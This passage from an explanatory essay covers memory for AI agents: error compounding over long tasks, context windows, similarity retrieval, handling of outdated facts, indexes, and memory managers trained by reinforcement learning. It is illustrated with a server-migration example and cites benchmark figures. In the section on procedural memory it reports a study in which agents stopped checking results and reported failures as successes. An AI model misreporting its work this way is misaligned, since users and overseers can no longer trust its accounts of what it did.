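When p is close to 1, the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small improvement on a test of single questions, but it makes the longest tasks the model can complete ten times longer. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress can seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling. The table also shows that tasks must be much shorter if a model has to complete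 them more reliably. A model that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 105 if it has to succeed nine times in ten.

The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate on every turn, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy must have fallen as it went along. At a constant accuracy, it would have had to be right no more than about 95.5% of the time on each turn to fall below 50% within 15 turns, and it was almost perfect on the first.

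### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues considered two reasons for the decline. The record might become harder to use as it gets longer with each turn, or the model might be influenced by mistakes already in the record. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, controlling the share of errors, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

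When every earlier answer was correct, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But as the researchers put more errors into the record, accuracy on turn 100 fell, even for the large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and a text with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the window for much the same reason, so a better model isn't necessarily less prone to the problem.

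Self-conditioning starts only once the record contains a mistake, so it can't explain how soon the first one comes. If errors were independent, an agent that had made a mistake would be as reliable as before on the next step and could often correct it. With self-conditioning, the agent is least reliable when it needs to recover. The formula also leaves out recovery, and an agent that can notice and undo a mistake may get much further than the table suggests.

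The effect may also occur in more realistic tasks, though the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated how many of the failures involved an agent repeating an earlier mistake. The share was about 20% for answering research questions, 48% for household tasks in a text-based game and 33% for shopping on a simulated website. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent can also repeat a mistake because it can't find a better action, so these cases don't show that the record of past errors caused the repetition.

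### Reasoning, self-checking and a shorter record

Reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to write out their thoughts before answering, didn't show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their previous answers were all wrong or all right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Training that rewards success may also have made them less likely to continue the text in the most probable way. The Gemma3 models, which are ordinary models, still did worse after a record with more errors when asked to think step by step.

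Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the most words each model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in every 9,750 steps. Taking a majority vote among several answers, using as many tokens as reasoning, made only a small difference.

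In theory, a model could learn to add a list of numbers without going through them in order, so the researchers repeated the test with a task where order matters, multiplying grids of four numbers. The models couldn't multiply even two grids without reasoning, but did much better with it.

Asking the models on each turn to verify their last total, and to recalculate the whole sum if necessary, had mixed results. The Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used so many tokens that the models' context windows filled up and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

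The researchers let Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns, and the fewer it could see, the longer it stayed accurate. This works for a running total because the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the next word. In the server migration, the same method would remove the billing rule from the model's view within minutes.

*LEAPS*, a year later, tested the same ability on much longer inputs, and its results were less favourable to reasoning. Several open reasoning models did worse than the same models before reasoning training. They tended to write out each change in turn, and one Qwen model ran out of tokens at item 817 of its list of cup swaps. Yen and colleagues allowed 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, while Sinha and colleagues allowed reasoning models 32,000 per turn. But raising the allowance from 16,000 to 32,000 in *LEAPS* brought little improvement. The two studies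 are compatible if reasoning helps only when the model has enough tokens to work through the steps, and if 32,000 is too few for inputs of this length.

### What a large window replaces

A large context window can replace much of what SF had to build, as long as the job fits inside it. The agent doesn't need codes to make the billing rule memorable or a tree of places to find it again, and the rule can't be left out of a summary because nothing is summarized. If the engineer asks on the second afternoon what the rule was, a model like GPT-6 Astra should be able to quote it.

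The window is a poorer substitute for connecting each new sentence with what it changes, as expert readers do. An agent can have the rule in its window and still miss that a script about dates breaks it, just as BB could remember a chess position and not know what to play. It can also give the rule too little weight. OpenAI reports that its earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and lost track of the original constraints, and that GPT-6 Astra does this less.

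Keeping everything also means keeping the mistakes. If the agent spends an hour on a repair that doesn't work, its failed attempts stay in the window and may lead it to make similar ones. But if the attempts are deleted, the agent might try the same repair again. It would probably be best to keep the reason for the failure and delete the attempts, but then a person or the agent has to decide what to keep.

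Long jobs still exceed the window. If each command and its output use 500 tokens, 2,000 commands fill a million-token window, and the migration takes several thousand commands. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given their models places to keep notes. Anthropic found that access to files improved Claude Fable 5's results in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it had improved Claude Opus 4.8's, so better models may make better use of notes rather than need them less. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. The billing rule would then remain in the old text, but the agent would have to think to search for it before running the date script.

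## Storing text and retrieving it by similarity

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the harness can run that search automatically, using the agent's current question or task as the query, so the agent no longer has to remember that a rule exists. But the search still has to match a script about dates to a rule about billing, and the two texts aren't similar.

### From text to vectors

RAG begins before anyone asks a question:

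1. Software splits the stored text into passages, often of 100 to 200 words.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model is a neural network trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors.
3. When a query arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too.
4. Software ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's.
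5. The best few passages, perhaps five, go into the context window, and the language model answers with them in view.

The usual measure for the ranking is cosine similarity. For a query q and a passage p, it is

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The dot product q · p is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors, and each length is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. Because the formula divides by the lengths, only the directions of the vectors affect the similarity. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have 0.

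Suppose each vector has just three numbers, which show how much a text concerns dates, billing, and databases or scripts. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such simple meanings.) The agent is about to write its date script, and the harness uses the task as the query: "Convert all old-format dates in the database." The query's vector is (4, 0, 3). The store holds four passages from the migration. The last column of the table shows their ranking for a different query, "Which billing tables can a script change?", with the vector (0, 3, 4).

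| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the date query | Similarity to the billing query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old system writes dates as day/month/year | (8, 1, 4) | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Test conversion scripts on a copy first | (3, 0, 4) | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| The script that copied the staff tables finished overnight | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Never alter the billing records | (0, 4, 3) | 0.36 | 0.96 |

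For the first passage and the date query, the similarity is (4×8 + 0×1 + 3×4) / (5 × 9), or 44/45. If the harness inserts the best three passages, the agent sees how the old system wrote dates, a reminder to test its script, and a useless note about staff tables, but not the rule. Inserting a fourth passage would include the rule here, but in a real store thousands of passages might rank ahead of it.

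The rule ranks first for the billing query, but the agent would write that query only if it already suspected that billing mattered. Keyword search wouldn't help either, because the only word the rule shares with the date query is "the".

### Cues made from the question

SF had his tree of places before he heard the first digit, and JC knew that every order would include a meat, a degree of cooking, a dressing and a starch. Each could retrieve what he had stored without a question to prompt him, by going through all his cues in order, and he could tell from an empty place that something was missing.

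RAG derives its retrieval cue from the question. The software computes a vector for each passage in advance, but it can find a passage only if the query happens to resemble it, and the agent has no list of cues to go through. The software also returns the five best matches even if the passage the agent needs isn't among them, so the agent can't tell from the results that a rule is missing.

Human memory and RAG also rely on different kinds of cues. In experiments that followed Tulving and Pearlstone's, people recalled a word best when given a cue they had seen while studying it, even if the cue was only weakly related to the word. An embedding model compares texts by their general meaning, which is closer to cueing a word with its strongest everyday associate. If the engineer had mentioned the rule during a conversation about date formats, a person might remember it when that topic came up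 again. RAG would make that connection only if the same passage contained both the rule and the discussion of date formats.

One great advantage of RAG over the methods of SF and JC is that it doesn't depend on knowing the structure of the material. It accepts any text and can answer questions that nobody foresaw.

### A memory palace in a database

MemPalace, an open-source memory system released in April 2026, seems to offer agents the structure that RAG lacks. Its developers modelled it on the method of loci, so the store is laid out as a palace, with a wing for each broad subject, rooms for topics within a wing, and drawers that hold passages word for word. The engineer's rule might go in a drawer in the "billing" room of the "server migration" wing. Within two weeks of the launch, more than 47,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

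Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, examined MemPalace's code and found that the palace exists only as labels. All the drawers are in a single collection in ChromaDB, a standard database for RAG, and each is labeled with its wing and room so that a search can be limited to one of them. Otherwise, MemPalace works like ordinary RAG. It splits files into 800-character passages, each overlapping the next by 100 characters, and ChromaDB's default embedding model turns each passage into 384 numbers.

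The project attracted attention with its score on *LongMemEval* (2024), a benchmark for the memory of chat assistants. The benchmark has 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant over many sessions. Some questions are about a single detail, and others require the system to combine several sessions, reason about time, or track facts that changed. The system should also decline to answer when the conversations don't contain the answer.

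MemPalace's headline figure was 96.6%, but this is a measure of search, called recall@5, and not of correct answers. A search succeeds if at least one of the five results it returns comes from a session that contains the answer. Dey and Viradecha list the scores for different versions of the system:

| Version | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| Plain search of the original text | 96.6% |
| Search that favours matching rooms | 89.4% |
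| Search of compressed text | 84.2% |

The best of these versions doesn't use the palace. An independent audit found that anyone could reproduce its score with ChromaDB and the original conversations. Dey and Viradecha therefore credit the embedding model and the decision to store the text word for word for the score. They argue that the method of loci works for people because it draws on the brain's navigation systems, which a database lacks. The palace may still help users keep track of what they have stored.

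Using the rooms lowered the score by about seven points, although the project had advertised a 34% improvement from the palace structure. Both results are plausible because a label narrows the search, which helps if the agent picks the right room but excludes the answer if it doesn't. An agent that searched only the "dates" room before writing its script would miss the billing rule.

Compression lowered the score by more than 12 points. Software that summarises a conversation must select what to keep before anyone knows what will be asked, and it may also replace the words that a later question would have matched. But summaries may not always be worse. Mem0, a rival system that uses a language model to extract facts and stores those, went from about 49% to 93.4% on LongMemEval after its makers changed its method in April 2026. The two systems' scores may not be comparable, though. MemPalace's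 developers withdrew their comparison tables because the tables compared its recall with the accuracy of other systems' answers.

They also withdrew a claimed score of 100%, which they had reached partly by looking at the questions the system got wrong and adjusting the system. A version that also used a language model scored 98.4% on 450 questions they had not used for tuning.

MemPalace scored 96.6% at finding a relevant session, but only about 67% of its answers were correct. The search may find one session when a question needs two, or the model may misread the text it receives. The benchmark is also fairly easy for search. According to Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a company's announcement of a rival benchmark, 85% of the questions need no more than two earlier sessions, and updated or deleted facts rarely come up.

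Two less prominent features of MemPalace would be more useful for the billing rule. One is a tool that lists the rooms in a wing, which would let an agent go through them one by one, as SF went through his places. The other is a text of about 170 to 900 tokens that loads at the start of every session. If the engineer put the rule there, the agent would see it without needing a cue. But this works only for a few rules, and someone has to know which ones are important enough to include.

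*LongMemEval* describes another remedy, storing each passage under extra cues. Software extracted facts from each passage and added them to the text that queries are matched against, which improved both the search and the answers. The billing rule, for example, could be stored with a note that it applies to any script that writes to the whole database. Like the design based on long-term working memory, this helps only if the software correctly predicts the situations in which the passage will be needed.

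### Records of agents at work

Much of an agent's record, unlike a conversation, consists of commands, tables, error messages and web code, and what happens at one step depends on what the agent did earlier. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from such records, covering six kinds of work that include browsing the web, fixing software, querying databases and playing games. People with research experience in agents wrote 12 questions for each record, 2,496 in all. The questions test whether a system can recall events, understand what made an action possible, track things that changed, and pick out what matters.

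The records average 57,000 tokens, about half the length of the conversations in LongMemEval, so the researchers could compare each memory system with giving the model the whole record. Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered 52% of the questions correctly with the whole record in its window, 46% with the best existing memory system, and 42% with plain similarity search. Mem0, in a version from before its April improvements, scored 21%.

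Zhao and colleagues put much of the blame on similarity search, because a cause need not resemble its effect. Suppose that early in the migration the agent changes how a new server encodes text, and 200 commands later an import fails. A query based on the error message will match other errors and other imports. The encoding change caused the failure but may otherwise have nothing in common with the error message.

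To see where the memory systems lost information, the researchers used BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms and objects. They first gave the model only the parts of the record that contained the answer, then the same parts as each memory system had stored them. Finally, they let each system find the evidence itself.

| System | Original evidence | Evidence as stored | Evidence the system found |
|---|---|---|---|
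| HippoRAG2 | 46% | 37% | 21% |
| Mem1 | 46% | 29% | 20% |
| AMem | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| MemoryBank | 46% | 27% | 26% |

Almost all of MemoryBank's loss came from rewriting the record, while HippoRAG2 lost more in the search. But the model was wrong more than half the time even when given exactly the right evidence, so memory was only part of the problem.

Zhao and colleagues then built a system that records causes explicitly. A language model reads each action and what the agent saw just before and after it, then lists which objects changed and what led to what. Software joins these lists into a graph whose links run from causes to effects. For each question, the system first fetches the five most similar points in the graph. If the model judges these insufficient, it can follow links to neighbouring points or write a short program to search by keyword. In a sample of 200 questions, it followed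 links for 10% and searched by keyword for 23.5%.

In the encoding example, a query about the failed import would find the point for that import, and a link from there would lead back to the changed setting, so the query would not have to resemble the setting.

With Qwen3-32B, this system answered 57% of the questions, about 11 percentage points more than the best rival memory system and 5 more than putting the whole record in the context window. Its score fell to 43% without the causal graph and to 44% without the two search tools. Both figures are close to the 42% for plain similarity search, so the graph and the tools seem to help little without each other.

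The detailed scores don't fully support the researchers' explanation. Compared with the whole record, plain similarity search lowered accuracy from 61% to 48% on recall and from 49% to 35% on things that had changed. On questions about causes, it fell only from 52% to 50%. Perhaps those questions named the events involved, which would have given the search a good cue. An agent in the middle of a task has no such cue. In TextWorld, a text-based game where the agent had to act rather than answer questions, it succeeded 37.5% of the time with similarity search, 47.5% with the whole record and 51.5% with the causal graph.

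Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the design of the memory matters more than the size of the model. Going from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters improved accuracy by only about four points on average. But GPT-5.2 answered 72% of the questions with the whole record in its context window, which is a bigger gain over Qwen3-32B than the graph produced. For records this short, a better model with no memory system may be the simpler choice. The graph should matter more for longer records. In the simulated worlds, Qwen models that read the whole record became much less accurate beyond 32,000 tokens, while the graph system kept its accuracy up to 128,000.

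### Facts that change

Suppose the engineer relaxes the rule on the second morning, so that the agent may change dates in the billing records but not amounts. The store then has two instructions about the same records, and a query about billing will match both. SF had the same kind of interference when he put a new group of digits in a place he had already used. He had some sense of which list was the latest, though, whereas a similarity score contains no information about time.

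In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) measured how often similarity search ranks an outdated fact first. The test used 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The store contained every version of each fact, and each query asked for the current one. With the same embedding model as MemPalace, the search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of the facts tested. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) found the problem in software work too. When a model using RAG was asked about code and settings that had changed, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time.

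Murshed tried the obvious remedy of using dates. When his software took the two most similar statements and put the newer one first, the current version came first 92.5% of the time. But the old version was nearly always still among the top five results, so the model had to choose between them. One of the two models he tested gave worse answers after this reordering. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that when agents receive an old value and a new one together, some average the two, some ask the user, and some pick the old one.

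In one comparison, Murshed tested two versions of the memory, one that had deleted outdated facts and one that had kept them. Both returned the same statement first for all 468 test questions, so they differed only in the rest of the results. Without dates, one model answered 29.5 percentage points more questions correctly when the outdated facts were deleted, and the other answered 65.6 points more.

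To delete an old fact, the software must detect that a new statement is about the same thing. When every statement used full names, matching those names put the current fact first 97% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, this fell to 17%, because the software filed each short form as a new subject. The common method of treating very similar statements as versions of one fact fell from 86% to 51%. Murshed matched partial names in both the query and the stored statements, which put the current fact first 83% of the time. In effect, this gives each subject a fixed place in memory, as SF did with his groups of digits.

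An agent can do worse with outdated memories than with no memory. *When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that navigated a simulated space with deadly squares, using stored notes about where things were. In one setting, GPT-4o succeeded in 14.4% of runs when it trusted outdated notes and 28.8% with no notes. It died in 74% of the runs with the notes and 28% without them. The notes often sent it straight to a deadly square, so its failed runs were about half as long as its successful ones.

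Memories of how to do things can cause the same trouble. *AdMem* (2026) reports that an agent with an unmanaged store of procedures did worse than one with no memory, and argues that this was largely because the store kept everything. In *Experience Rot* (2026), researchers changed a tool without announcing it and left the documentation incomplete. Agents that had used the tool successfully before did worse than beginners because they had stopped checking their results. They also reported failures as successes. Labelling memories with the tool's version didn't reliably help, but checking the stored result did, though it required extra calls to the model.

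*TEPA* (2026) reverses how tools behave partway through, which directly tests a memory that only accumulates. It compares each method with an agent that has no memory, and counts a method's memory as polluted if it scores lower than that agent. Most memory tests only compare memory systems with each other, so they can't show whether the agent would have done better without any of them.

Accumulating memories can also help, however. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), agents answered questions from company databases, and every kind of memory raised their pass rate, from 39% to between 61% and 73%. Even when the databases' structure changed partway through, an agent that stored only its past experience finished with a score of 0.500, against 0.215 for an agent with no memory. An agent whose memory software also checked the databases reached 0.565. A single wrong note about a deadly square can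 end a run, but much of what these agents had learned about the databases presumably still held after the change.

Deleting memories is also risky. *AMBER* (2026) compared web agents that rewrote their memory at each step with agents that only added to it. After five steps, a message that an action was invalid survived in less than 1% of the rewritten memories. The agents that rewrote their memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for the agents that only added to it. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found that losing a current fact that a question depends on did considerably more damage than keeping an outdated one. In the migration, an agent that deleted the whole billing rule when the engineer relaxed it would be at greater risk of error than one that kept both versions.

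An agent can avoid much of this by keeping old facts but leaving them out of answers about the present. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) links each new fact to the one it replaces. The agent then retrieves only the newest version when asked about current rules, but can still retrieve the old one when asked what the engineer said yesterday. On a test of combining and updating facts, the method beat the best alternative by 11 to 26 percentage points, depending on the model.

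### What an index guarantees

Linking a new fact to an old one is much easier if both have the same address, such as the name of a person or a database table. In *The Library Theorem*, Mainen (2026) works out how much searching an agent can avoid with an organised index of addresses.

The theorem concerns a store of N pages, each small enough to fit in the context window, from which the agent can read only one page at a time. Without an index, the agent can't know what a page contains before reading it. If the page it needs is equally likely to be anywhere in the store, the agent has to read (N + 1)/2 pages on average and all N in the worst case.

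Now suppose the store has an index in the form of a tree. The first index page has b headings, each leading to another page that covers one part of the store in more detail. Every index page the agent reads divides the remaining possibilities by b, so the number of pages it has to read is at most

⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up and the extra 1 is the page itself. With 10,000 pages and 100 headings on each index page, the agent reads three pages instead of about 5,000. SF's tree gave him the same kind of saving.

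An index saves more reading when the agent stores its own work and repeatedly searches it. An agent that adds one page and makes one search per step would read about 250,000 pages over 1,000 steps without an index, and no more than about 3,000 with one. The total grows with the square of the number of steps without an index, but only slightly faster than the number of steps with one.

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that this kind of tree speeds up database searches, and Mainen applies the result to agents. The proof assumes that an index already exists, that adding a new page to it takes little work, and that the agent looks up an exact address. It therefore doesn't cover similarity search, which may be very fast and still return the wrong passage. It also doesn't show whether the agent will look under the right heading. For example, an index could lead from "billing" to the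 rule in three steps, but an agent thinking about dates would have to think of billing first.

Mainen tested the prediction by asking GPT-4o-mini to find the value that went with a number in a store with ten entries per page. With 500 entries in random order, the model typically read 21 pages, but only one if it had an index. At 2,000 entries, a typical search used about 914,000 tokens without an index and 6,000 with one. A bad index, like a store of outdated memories, is evidently worse than none. When Mainen shuffled the index so that its headings led to the wrong pages, accuracy with 500 entries fell to 58%, compared with 94% for a model with no index.

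A stronger model can partly make up for a missing index. When the pages were in numerical order, GPT-5.4 found the right one in about five reads by repeatedly halving the range, a method GPT-4o-mini couldn't sustain. With an index, GPT-5.4 needed only one read.

GPT-4o-mini had a different problem with encyclopedia entries, whose contents it already knew from training. With 200 entries and a two-level index, it was right only 27% of the time. In most attempts it never opened a page and kept producing plausible answers until it ran out of tokens. Mainen attributes this to the familiar content, because the same index worked well for random strings and plain numbers. But a one-level index gave 100% accuracy on the same 200 entries, so the second level must have contributed. He didn't report this test for GPT-5.4, which may not have the same weakness.

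He recommends having language models build the index, since they can identify what a text is about, and having ordinary software do the lookups. In the migration, before running a script, the harness could work out which tables it will change and fetch every rule filed under them. The date script changes billing tables, so the agent would see the billing rule even though neither the task nor the query mentioned billing. Like JC going round a table of customers, the harness would go through a complete list of cues that it could reproduce whenever needed. It would still miss an instruction such as "ask me before doing anything customers might notice", because that instruction can't be filed under any table.

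## Agents that learn when to write and read their memory

An agent could still find an instruction that fits under no table if, before every step, it searched its memory for anything the engineer had said that applied. Most agents search much less often, partly because searching takes time. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested what happens when a search is fast enough to run at every step. They cite Ericsson and Kintsch's long-term working memory (LT-WM) as a precedent, arguing that experts can use long-term memory this way because their retrieval is fast.

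Besides speed, that theory requires experts to anticipate what they will need to retrieve and to form cues that will still work when they need it. An agent can gain speed by moving its memory to faster storage, but the other two abilities have to come from instructions or training.

### What a lookup costs

In a lookup by similarity, turning the query into a vector takes about 0.2 seconds when the embedding model runs on a remote server, and searching the store takes about 0.11 seconds when the store is remote too. Khan and Lipizzi work out how many lookups an agent can afford if memory may take up no more than a share β of its time. Suppose each step takes r seconds of reasoning, each lookup takes c seconds, and the agent makes f lookups per step. Then

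f × c ≤ β × (r + f × c)

and solving for f gives the largest number the agent can afford:

f_max = β / (1 − β) × r / c

If lookups may take up 10% of the agent's total time, each step takes one second excluding lookups, and each lookup takes 0.312 seconds, the agent can make 0.1/0.9 × 1/0.312, or about 0.36, lookups per step, which is roughly one every three steps. With the store and a small embedding model on the agent's own machine, a lookup takes a little over 0.0001 seconds, so the agent can make about 950 per step within the same 10% limit.

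Human experts manage with much slower access. McNamara and Kintsch put one retrieval from long-term memory at about 0.4 seconds, which by the same formula would allow only 0.28 retrievals per one-second step. That is presumably enough for readers because they don't need a full retrieval at every step. The right budget also depends on the task. Someone waiting for a reply will notice a delay of a few seconds, but 5,000 lookups at 0.312 seconds each would add only 26 minutes to a two-day migration.

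### Slow lookups and repeated work

To see whether slow lookups affect an agent's work, Khan and Lipizzi had agents go through 24 security alerts, six per turn, and decide which to investigate. Half the alerts were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The agents could see only their last four exchanges, so they often failed to recognise a duplicate. Before each investigation, ordinary software searched the store for a matching earlier investigation and cancelled the new one if it found a match. The software had 100 milliseconds per turn for these checks, and any investigations it hadn't checked by then went ahead.

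The table shows how many of the 12 duplicates the agents investigated again, on average over five sets of alerts.

| Delay added to each lookup | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| No checks, but one retrieval at the start of each turn | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The delay only reduced the number of checks that fit in the budget, from about 19 per run to none. It never changed what a lookup returned. The gap between no delay and 110 ms is unlikely to be due to chance, because only 2 of the 252 ways to split those ten runs into two equal groups would produce a gap as large.

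The last row weakens the case for searching at every step. Putting the store's contents in the context window once per turn worked almost as well as the fastest checks, and the small difference could easily be chance. So a slow store doesn't have to lead to repeated work. It did here because the software had to check before every action and had only a tenth of a second per turn for all its checks. Retrieving once per turn misses duplicates that arise within the turn, though, and this should matter more when an agent works for hours on one instruction, as in the migration. Khan and Lipizzi also expect this but haven't measured it. Khan developed the fast store they used.

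### Misses when the store lost nothing

In another experiment, a user planning a trip mentioned five lasting constraints, such as being vegetarian, and at the end of six turns asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages. Khan and Lipizzi ran four GPT-5 models five times each under several conditions. Without memory tools, the models recalled none of the constraints, even when the researchers warned them that earlier messages would disappear. With tools for saving and searching, the models recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 constraints on average.

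The store kept all 244 items the agents saved and answered every query, so the problem was how the agents used it. They couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved some constraints again in different words, up to four times. At the end they searched only once, and the search tool returned eight items, so copies of one constraint could crowd out another. In all 20 runs, the agent's answer contained exactly the constraints that were among those eight items. The missing constraints were available in the store but not accessible through that search, partly because of interference.

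Khan and Lipizzi then added software that silently skipped a save if the store already held something very similar. The agents got all five constraints in 18 of 20 new runs, although they searched no more than before. When the researchers later repeated the experiment, however, the smallest model did worse because in some runs it saved the facts but never searched for them.

A much simpler method did at least as well. When the instructions told the agents to restate every constraint at the end of every reply, they recalled all five in all 20 runs without a store. This is close to what SF did in his first days, when he repeated the digits to himself, but an agent can keep copying a list without his limit of seven items. In conversations of 25 turns, restating still worked perfectly, but it cost 23% to 58% more than having no memory because the agent had to write the whole list again each time.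 The store without duplicates was about as accurate and cost at most 26% more than having no memory. For one short rule about billing, restating might well be the better choice.

### Practice for a memory manager

These agents had instructions about memory but no practice in using it. Reinforcement learning is the nearest thing an agent has to practice. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the results, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach agents to search the web, but *Memory Type Varies* (2026) points out that an agent with its own memory must also decide what to remember and when to forget.

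In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models to remember long conversations, one to manage the memory and one to answer questions from it. After each turn of a conversation, software extracts the facts worth keeping and fetches related memories. The manager then adds the new fact, updates an existing memory with it, deletes a memory, or leaves the memory unchanged. When a question arrives, the software retrieves 60 memories by similarity, and the answering model picks out the useful ones before answering.

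In one of their examples, a man called Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained manager treated the second adoption as contradicting the first, so it deleted the memory about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager updated the first memory to record that Andrew had adopted both dogs.

Nobody told the manager which operation was right. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer exactly, and 0 if it didn't. Yan and colleagues kept the answering model fixed while they trained the manager, so that the manager's choices determined whether the answer improved. In the more successful of their two training methods, the manager makes several attempts at the same decision, and training compares their rewards:

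advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts leads to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7, and the others have about −0.6. Training makes the manager more likely to repeat the successful attempt and less likely to repeat the others. If all four attempts succeed, or all fail, their rewards are equal and the manager learns nothing from comparing them.

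Yan and colleagues trained the system on only 152 questions, then tested it on 1,307 others from the same benchmark, LoCoMo, and had another language model judge the answers. They compared it with ordinary RAG, two untrained memory systems (Mem0 and MemoryOS), and a version they trained to copy GPT-5's decisions.

| System | Correct with Llama 3.1 8B | Correct with Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 14% | 12% |
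| Mem0 | 46% | 53% |
| MemoryOS | 48% | 51% |
| Trained to copy GPT-5 | 59% | 61% |
| Trained by reinforcement | 63% | 62% |

Memory-R1's gains over the untrained systems are large, but those systems differ from it in more than training. Comparing Memory-R1 before and after training is a fairer test. Training raised judged accuracy by 17 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 13 with a 14-billion one. With the 7-billion model, accuracy fell slightly, from 58.4% to 57.5%, although the answers shared many more words with the reference answers. An exact-match reward favours short answers, so part of what the models learned was to answer briefly.

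With the Llama model, training the manager clearly improved accuracy. When only the answering model was trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy was 52.9%, almost ten points lower than when both were trained. Training both was only about three points better than training the manager alone.

### What exactly the agent learns

A memory manager makes many decisions before anyone asks a question, and a single score at the end doesn't show which of them helped. The manager trained in *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes about 37 decisions in each stretch of conversation. In nearly half of the groups of attempts, every attempt got the same score, so the manager couldn't learn anything from comparing them.

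Jia and colleagues therefore track how each memory is used afterwards. They quiz the system and log which memories it retrieves and which it cites in its answers. For questions that depend on a single turn of the conversation, they also delete the cited memory and ask again. If the original answer was correct, a memory gets 0.3 points if the search retrieved it, another 0.3 if the answer cited it, and 0.4 more if deleting it makes the answer wrong. A memory gets −1 if deleting it corrects a wrong answer. In the migration, the billing rule could get the full point, a note about staff tables that was never needed would get nothing, and an outdated version of the rule that misled the agent would get −1.

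In this way, the manager learns what to store and how to group it. An 8-billion-parameter model answered 70.2% of LoCoMo questions correctly after training on retrievals and citations, and 77.5% when the deletion tests were added. The system keeps every turn word for word, so the manager can't lose anything for good. Its job is closer to building an index, or to SF's work of attaching digits to places, than to deciding what to forget.

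An agent can instead learn the cue. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, leave the store alone and train a small model to write the next query, given what earlier queries have found. Suppose an import fails and the first search reveals which server received the file. The next query can then ask what changed on that server, which the error message gave no reason to ask. The reward depends on x, the share of the missing evidence that the query finds, and p, the share of all the evidence that the system had already found:

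reward = x × (1 + p × (1 − x))

If an answer needs four pieces of evidence and the system has two, a query that finds one more gets a reward of 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.625. A query that finds only the same two again gets no reward, even if it looks sensible.

After this training, the system scored 77.4% on LoCoMo using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 68.4% before training and 73.3% with an untrained model 50 times the size. The small model also depended on a graph that organised the evidence found so far. With a plain list instead of the graph, the large untrained model scored slightly higher than the small one on LoCoMo and five points higher on LongMemEval.

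Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, have the system learn how to rank memories. Similarity search first finds 200 candidates, and a language model can then score how relevant each one is to the question. Scoring all 200 every time takes a lot of computation, and most systems then discard the scores. Feng and colleagues keep them in a table with a row for each memory and a column for each question, and estimate the missing entries. Each estimate combines how useful the memory usually is, how many memories the question tends to match, and how well memories of this kind have suited questions of this kind.

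The language model scored all 200 candidates for the first ten questions about a conversation, but only 35 for each question after the fortieth. With ten memories in the context window, the system answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 82.2% for similarity search and 91.6% for scoring every candidate each time. It made 74% fewer scoring calls than the latter. The system depends on later questions resembling earlier ones, and the researchers didn't add memories during the test. A rule that had never been relevant would have no record to raise its rank.

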